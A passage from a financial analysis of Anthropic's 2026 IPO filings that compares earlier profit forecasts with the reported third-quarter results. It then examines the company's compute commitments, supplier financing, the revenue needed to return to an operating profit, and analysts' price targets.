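Zitron offered several other explanations for the profit. He suggested that Anthropic might be recording customers' advance payments as revenue before it had done the work. American accounting rules generally don't allow that, and the second-quarter revenue in Anthropic's filing was higher than the projection he distrusted. He also suggested that Anthropic might have cut back on training to free chips for customers, which remains possible. Research took most of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year, so even a modest cut could have helped the second quarter's result.

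He also found the company's revenue figures impossible to reconcile. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, had said in a court filing in March that revenue was "exceeding $5 billion to date", although the run rates Anthropic had announced implied considerably more by then. The accounts Anthropic has since published show total revenue of $5,012 million from 2023 to 2025, so Rao was probably giving the total up to the end of December 2025.

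Zitron's forecast of later costs was fairly good. He expected Anthropic to spend about $11.25 billion a quarter on compute from July, including $3.75 billion with SpaceX. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent less than that in total, $9.9 billion, but more with SpaceX, about $5.0 billion if Bloomberg identified Customer B correctly.

### The July forecast of more than $1 billion

On July 8, a week into the third quarter, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a forecast for the quarter. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) used a model that estimates Anthropic's finances by product and by customer type. The title doesn't specify the kind of profit, and whether the forecast was right depends on that. The table is in millions of dollars, with a derived figure in italics.

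| Measure of profit | Q3 2026 result | Above $1 billion? |
| --- | ---: | --- |
| Net result | −23,291 | No |
| Operating result | −567 | No |
| Operating result without the donation charge | *1,393* | Yes |
| Adjusted operating income | 2,463 | Yes |
| Adjusted net income | 3,167 | Yes |

Brookhart and colleagues probably meant something closer to adjusted operating income. They write that the Journal's article on Anthropic's finances had confirmed the accuracy of their model, so they were presumably forecasting the same kind of profit as the Journal's $559 million. In that case the forecast was correct, and even cautious. If they meant operating income under standard accounting rules, they were wrong by at least $1.6 billion.

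They could also have been right if they counted share-based pay as a cost but left out the donation charge. An outside analyst could hardly have predicted in early July how many shares employees would donate by September.

They also said Anthropic could become the first $6 trillion company, and they sell their financial model to investors. Readers had good reason to check what "profit" meant before relying on the headline, though neither fact makes the profit forecast wrong.

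### The preliminary figures of August and October

In August, Anthropic showed prospective investors preliminary results for the second quarter. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported revenue above $11.5 billion and positive adjusted operating income. It warned that the figures could change, but the revenue figure proved accurate.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). That rate is equivalent to $16.25 billion a quarter, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only 4% higher. A forecast that assumed the spring's growth would continue would have been much too high.

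Anthropic gave investors its first third-quarter figures on October 14, at an event at its San Francisco headquarters that Amodei and Rao attended. According to Dina, the company reported revenue of $16.8 billion, an adjusted profit and positive cash flow. The Financial Times reported the figures first, and Reuters and Bloomberg then reported the same revenue. None of the three explained which costs the adjusted profit excluded.

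*Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) also noted that Anthropic's definition of profitability was unclear. It called the adjusted profit the company's first, but Anthropic had already reported positive adjusted operating income for the second quarter.

Anthropic's statements to investors were consistent with its later accounts, which include an adjusted profit and positive operating cash flow. But an investor who had read only the press reports would not have known about the operating loss. Anthropic disclosed the loss 19 days after the event, before pricing its shares.

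Some people suspected that Anthropic was hiding the quarter's results, because its first public filing, on October 26, didn't include them in full. Mowshowitz thought it unrealistic to expect full results by then, since the company would have had only 26 days after the quarter ended to prepare accounts to the standard a share sale requires. He expected the results in the next amendment, and Anthropic published them there a week later.

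### The gap between 11% and 15%

Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, or about $1.85 billion on revenue of $16.8 billion. The filed margin is 15%, and Anthropic later reported $2.463 billion, about $600 million more.

Higher revenue explains only part of the gap. The filed revenue was about $156 million above the October figure. Even if all of the extra revenue became profit, about $460 million of the gap would remain.

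A different definition doesn't easily explain the gap either. Anthropic's margin would have been about 8% if it had excluded the donation charge but counted share-based pay, and 3% if it had counted the charge but excluded share-based pay, neither of which is close to 11%.

The 11% could also be the margin for the first nine months of the year, which someone mistakenly attributed to the third quarter. That would require share-based pay and donations of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter, which is plausible because they came to about $1.26 billion in the second and $3.03 billion in the third. But there is no direct evidence of this, and Anthropic may have revised its estimate of costs as it closed its books. The cause of the gap is unknown, but the 15% is the better figure because it comes from the accounts that Anthropic filed with the SEC.

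### Did the May warning come true?

The Journal's May article warned that Anthropic "might not remain profitable for the full year" because it planned to spend more on compute. Zitron quotes the sentence, which doesn't make clear whether the prediction came from Anthropic or the Journal. Aesop Academy attributes a similar warning to the investor materials and explains that the costs of agreements with Google and SpaceX would rise later in the year.

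The warning came true the next quarter as measured by operating income, and higher compute spending was a main cause. But Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was larger in the third quarter than in the second, so the warning has not come true so far on that measure. If the $559 million excluded share-based pay, adjusted operating income is the fairer measure for judging a warning about how long that profit would last.

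Curry (2026) made a firmer prediction in *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses*, writing on May 22 that it would be surprising if Anthropic kept posting profitable quarters. He pointed to its frequent outages and to investments from Amazon and Google that required it to spend some of the money on their cloud services. Anthropic did post an operating loss in the third quarter, but the expense it singled out in November was short-term compute, most of which probably came from SpaceX rather than Amazon or Google.

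Curry and Zitron both expected rising compute costs to end the profit, and neither mentioned donation matching. Without the donation-matching charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter too, and their predictions would have failed on either measure.

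## Could long-term compute contracts bring the operating profit back?

Dina reports from the amended filing that Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open. If short-term compute costs at least 13% more than multi-year compute, the switch would have prevented the third quarter's operating loss.

But Anthropic's short-term spending will probably rise before it falls. Once all of SpaceX's capacity arrives in December, it will cost about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost twice what Anthropic spent on all its short-term compute in the third quarter. Anthropic can't leave both SpaceX agreements before the end of May 2027.

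### Anthropic Direct

When Anthropic rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon, one price covers the chips, the building, the electricity and the staff. Under a newer program, Anthropic Direct, it arranges these separately. According to Forlini, partners find the site, secure the power and run the data center, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from this, presumably because it no longer pays for a cloud provider's profit. The program also makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

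Anthropic commits to the building first and to most of the chips later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. But Anthropic may have to pay for a building before it has chips to put in it, and while it still rents from SpaceX, it could be paying for old and new capacity at the same time.

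The table shows when the main pieces of long-term capacity should arrive, in addition to the AMD and TeraWulf capacity due in 2027 and 2028.

| Capacity | Timing |
| --- | --- |
| First Anthropic Direct data center | began running in 2026 |
| Leases signed by June 30, 2026, worth $321.4 billion | start between 2026 and 2028 |
| Chips under a $63 billion lease with Broadcom's backing | deliveries from 2027 |
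| Additional capacity using Google's chips | 2028 to 2031 |

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, puts Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. On that schedule, Anthropic would add 4.5 gigawatts in 2027, far more than the just over 0.3 gigawatts it first rented from SpaceX, so it should be able to replace the short-term compute by the end of that year.

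Anthropic may not want to stop renting short-term compute. If demand keeps exceeding supply, it will use the new data centers to serve more customers and keep renting from SpaceX as well, so short-term compute would become a smaller share of the total. Anthropic would be most likely to drop it if demand were weak, when a lower price per chip would help less.

Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish data centers sooner. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* says that every server Anthropic switches on early "could be wildly profitable", and Parekh estimates the gain at $1.3 billion for each month saved. Such estimates depend on customers being ready to use the servers as soon as they start running.

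### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of commitments on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. The table uses the later figures, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, and derived figures are in italics.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
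| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | *380.9* | *117* |
| 2031 to 2045 | *449.3* | *30* |

The heaviest payments therefore come between late 2027 and the end of 2030. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under compute agreements that don't specify a fixed amount. Those payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

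Anthropic could avoid about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total, because that amount belongs to agreements that Anthropic or its supplier can end, or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. The remaining $681.6 billion, about three-quarters, belongs to agreements without such terms.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists the terms for the four largest cloud suppliers as of October. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

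| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |
| Google | about 114.5 | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | 110.0 | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it never delivered |

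The Google minimum had risen to about $121.3 billion by the amended prospectus, according to Sacra.

The four commitments in the table add up to $389.9 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts all cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, including deals with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. The remaining $420 billion or so of the $895.4 billion is presumably mostly leases for chips and data centers.

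The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require Anthropic to spend minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage". The three minimums come to about $9 billion a quarter if spread evenly over the agreements' remaining terms, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter.

Some of the long-term costs can also rise. Global Data Center Hub reports that some power and data center agreements last 20 years, with prices that increase annually, and that Anthropic must cover uncapped fuel costs. Several planned sites will burn natural gas, so higher gas prices would make their compute more expensive. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom last only five years, so a 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips, and Anthropic will have to find new chips to use the power.

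### Suppliers that also provide financing

Broadcom, Google and Amazon have agreed to provide up to $77 billion of financing, which reduces how much cash Anthropic needs at first.

Broadcom's share is $42 billion. Anthropic can pay the rent on Broadcom's chips with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

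This interest would count toward Anthropic's net loss but not its operating loss, so Anthropic could return to an operating profit while borrowing costs offset part of the gain.

Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion through December 2030, on top of about $10 billion of shares it bought under a March agreement. To get the money, Anthropic must meet revenue targets and conditions in certain compute agreements. If Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering, the amount fell by up to $10 billion. Google bought shares privately in November, so less than $20 billion may be left.

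Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, which it will release $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. In return, Amazon gets shares, up to 12% of the company, and interest-free notes for any amount above that.

Google's financing gives Anthropic little protection against a fall in sales, because Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far.

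Dina reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone will also fund a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Cape Fear Advisors describes another such arrangement, in which a company that owns Google's chips has about $35 billion of debt and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. The guarantees protect the lenders and make it easier for Anthropic to get chips without buying them, but Anthropic still has to make the lease payments.

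### How much revenue would Anthropic need?

The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months to September 2027 averages about $17.7 billion a quarter, 79% more than Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter. The table shows the average quarterly revenue Anthropic would need to reach three goals if the full $70.7 billion became compute expense in those 12 months and Anthropic bought no other compute. All figures are derived.

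| Goal | Average quarterly revenue | Steady growth needed per quarter |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Avoid an operating loss, with other expenses at their third-quarter level | $25 billion | 17% |
| Keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter | $30 billion | 25% |
| Return compute to 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter | $37 billion | 34% |

The first row adds the third quarter's $7.7 billion of other operating expenses to the $17.7 billion of compute. It is the easiest goal to reach because it assumes those expenses stop growing. That is unlikely, since the company is hiring and still has billions of dollars of share-based pay to record.

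Anthropic could make an operating profit without returning to the second quarter's compute ratio. With revenue of $30 billion and compute at 58% of revenue, it would have about $12.7 billion left for everything else. Its other expenses could rise by about two-thirds from their third-quarter level before it made a loss.

Sacra's latest run-rate estimate, for the end of October, is $80 billion, or $20 billion a quarter. Over a year, revenue would have to average 27% more than that to avoid a loss, 52% more to keep the third quarter's ratio and 84% more to regain the second quarter's. Revenue will probably grow during the year, so Anthropic could fall short in the first few months and make up for it later. Its compute bill should also start lower and rise as new capacity arrives.

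All three goals require slower growth than the third quarter's 47%, but only the first requires less than the 18% that October's run rate implies for the fourth quarter.

### Payments and expenses differ in timing

The $70.7 billion in scheduled commitments doesn't directly predict expenses, because Anthropic may have to pay for capacity before or after the period in which it uses it.

Suppose the AI translation firm pays $40 million in 2026 to reserve chips from 2027 through 2030. Its cash falls by $40 million in 2026, but it records an expense of $10 million in each of the next four years. If some of Anthropic's $70.7 billion consists of such advance payments, compute expense will be lower than assumed in the table.

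Rent increases have the opposite effect. If Anthropic leases a data center for 20 years at a rent that rises 3% annually, it normally records the average annual rent as its expense every year. In the first year, that expense would be about 34% higher than the rent it pays. Anthropic has agreed to annual increases in some of its 20-year contracts, so at first, new sites could reduce its operating profit by more than the cash it spends on them.

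Operating profit also depends on the type of lease. American accounting rules treat some equipment leases, called finance leases, much like a purchase with a loan. The company records most of the cost as an operating expense but counts part of each payment as interest, which it subtracts after calculating operating income. Forlini puts Anthropic's rent under one set of five-year leases at $125.2 billion excluding interest, or about $6.3 billion a quarter once all the equipment is in use. If these are finance leases, moving from SpaceX's chips to leased ones would raise operating profit even if the total cost stayed the same.

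Anthropic records the cost of equipment it buys outright more slowly, over the years it uses the equipment. It will do this for a large purchase of power generation equipment in November, which Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*.

The $70.7 billion is also an incomplete forecast because it includes only what Anthropic had already promised to spend. If demand exceeds expectations again, Anthropic will probably buy more short-term compute during the year. But the $70.7 billion probably also includes about $12.4 billion in payments under the SpaceX agreements from June through September 2027, which Anthropic could avoid by leaving those agreements by the end of May.

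### What if demand falls?

A long contract lowers the price of each chip, but Anthropic has to pay even if it doesn't need the chip. Suppose the translation firm can rent the same capacity for $100 million a year under a long contract or $125 million under short ones. If it needs all the capacity, the long contract saves $25 million. If it needs only 70%, it still pays $100 million under the long contract, when it could have paid $87.5 million under short ones.

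The two options cost the same if the firm uses 80% of the capacity. For a premium *p*, the long contract is cheaper if the firm uses more than 1 / (1 + *p*) of what it reserved. If short-term compute costs 20% more, Anthropic has to use more than about 83% of its long-term capacity to save money. If short-term compute costs twice as much, it has to use more than 50%. The calculation also assumes that the premium lasts. Anthropic says that short-term compute "currently" costs more, and a surplus of chips could make it cheaper than a long contract.

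Kahn thinks the main danger is that many customers can leave with little or no notice while Anthropic's own obligations remain. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

Fixed contracts also make it harder to save money by cutting research, which a company in trouble would normally do first. If Anthropic has to pay for the chips anyway, canceling an experiment saves almost nothing unless the company can use the chips to serve paying customers or rent them to someone else. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, but it found a customer during a compute shortage. Anthropic would be looking for one when demand was weak, and its contracts might not allow subleasing.

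To commit more customers for longer, Anthropic offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending that they can't cancel. Contracted revenue that the company had yet to record rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. It grew more slowly than revenue, and the September total equals about a fifth of Anthropic's compute commitments due over the next 12 months.

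### Cash, growth and customer retention

Anthropic's strongest reply is that it has enough money to survive a long period of weak demand. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of available credit. That was about twice the commitments due within 12 months. The two share sales in November raised another $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $264 billion.

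If revenue stayed at October's run rate of $80 billion a year through 2030, Anthropic would take in $340 billion over those four and a quarter years. It would owe $451.6 billion under its existing commitments and, if its other cash expenses stayed at the third quarter's level, spend about $79 billion more. The shortfall would be about $190 billion, which is less than the $264 billion it has available. Anthropic would run out of money by the end of 2030 only if revenue fell about 22% from October's level and stayed there.

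This rough test leaves out interest, tax and the Broadcom notes. It assumes that Anthropic pays all its commitments in cash, buys no compute beyond them, and never uses its right to leave the SpaceX agreements. But it suggests that Anthropic could keep paying its suppliers for some time if growth paused.

With quarterly revenue of $20 billion, compute costs of $17.7 billion and other expenses unchanged, Anthropic would still have an operating loss of about $5.3 billion. Money from investors can cover that loss but doesn't reduce it.

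Customers' past behavior gives Anthropic better grounds for expecting a profit. Sacra puts net revenue retention at about 900%, which normally means that customers who spent a total of $100 a year ago now spend about $900, even counting those who left. Companies that have built Claude into their daily work may also find it inconvenient to switch, even if their contracts allow it.

However, a high average can come mainly from customers whose use grew enormously, and this one covers a year in which AI agents were spreading quickly. It doesn't show how those customers would respond to a better or cheaper rival. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling its own legal product. Expanding into its customers' markets can therefore cost Anthropic some of the revenue it needs to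 pay for compute.

Amodei gave another reply at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, saying that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If its forecasts are sound, revenue should be higher than that about nine times out of ten. The shortage of compute in 2026 is some evidence that Anthropic was cautious.

But he said this before Anthropic made most of its current commitments. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, its fixed and minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and its leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Anthropic says it has underestimated its compute needs in the past. Having just paid heavily for ordering too little, it has a reason to order more next time and might become less cautious.

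### What analysts expect

Citizens Bank expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $52.5 billion in 2026 and $137 billion in 2027, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). Subtracting revenue for the first nine months from the 2026 forecast leaves about $19.3 billion for the fourth quarter, 14% more than in the third. October's run rate would produce slightly more, $20 billion.

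To reach $137 billion in 2027 from that starting point, revenue would have to grow about 24% a quarter. At that steady rate, Anthropic would take in about $110 billion between October 2026 and September 2027. After $70.7 billion of compute, it would have about $9.8 billion a quarter left for other expenses, compared with $7.7 billion in the third quarter. On Citizens' forecast, Anthropic could make an operating profit over those 12 months, but only a small one unless it limits its other expenses. Another large donation charge could eliminate that profit.

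Other analysts look further ahead. New Street Research expects Anthropic's revenue to exceed $500 billion in 2030 (Seyfferth, *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*, 2026). The research firm Melius expects an operating margin above 30% in the long run (钛媒体, *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*). Wedbush, an investment firm, has set a price target of $120 a share (EconoTimes, *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target*, 2026).

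| Firm | Price target | Above the $83 offer price |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| New Street | $105 | *27%* |
| Wedbush | $120 | *45%* |
| Citizens | $125 | 51% |
| Melius | $155 | 87% |

Reaching Melius's 30% margin would take much more than cheaper compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and 45 cents on everything else. Even if compute fell back to 48 cents, other expenses would have to drop by about half, to 22 cents, to reach that margin. Melius expects margins to improve as costs per task fall and research takes a smaller share of revenue.

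By December 1, at least a dozen analysts recommended buying Anthropic's shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Morningstar's research page on the shares, *ANT*, called them "marginally undervalued" at the offer price. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side*, reports the more skeptical view that a lot would have to go right for investors to beat the market, even if Anthropic sold its shares below the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion valuation it was seeking.

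Anthropic may also release its next model later than investors expected. Amodei wrote at the end of November that the company had delayed the model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, until January. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, doesn't expect a material effect on revenue unless the delay gets longer. The delay probably won't reduce compute expense much, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its chips anyway, but it could free some of them to serve customers.

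### How investors priced the shares

The $83 offer price doesn't show how much the operating loss mattered to investors. Anthropic had already disclosed the loss when it proposed its price range, so that range probably took the loss into account. The final price was above the proposed range, but it valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the valuation range Shao reports. The price can therefore suggest strong demand or a disappointment, depending on which range it is compared with.

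Trading since then is even harder to interpret. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, fell as low as $73.85 and were back at around $110 on December 1. The fourth quarter had not yet ended, so investors had no new quarterly accounts to show whether the operating profit was returning.
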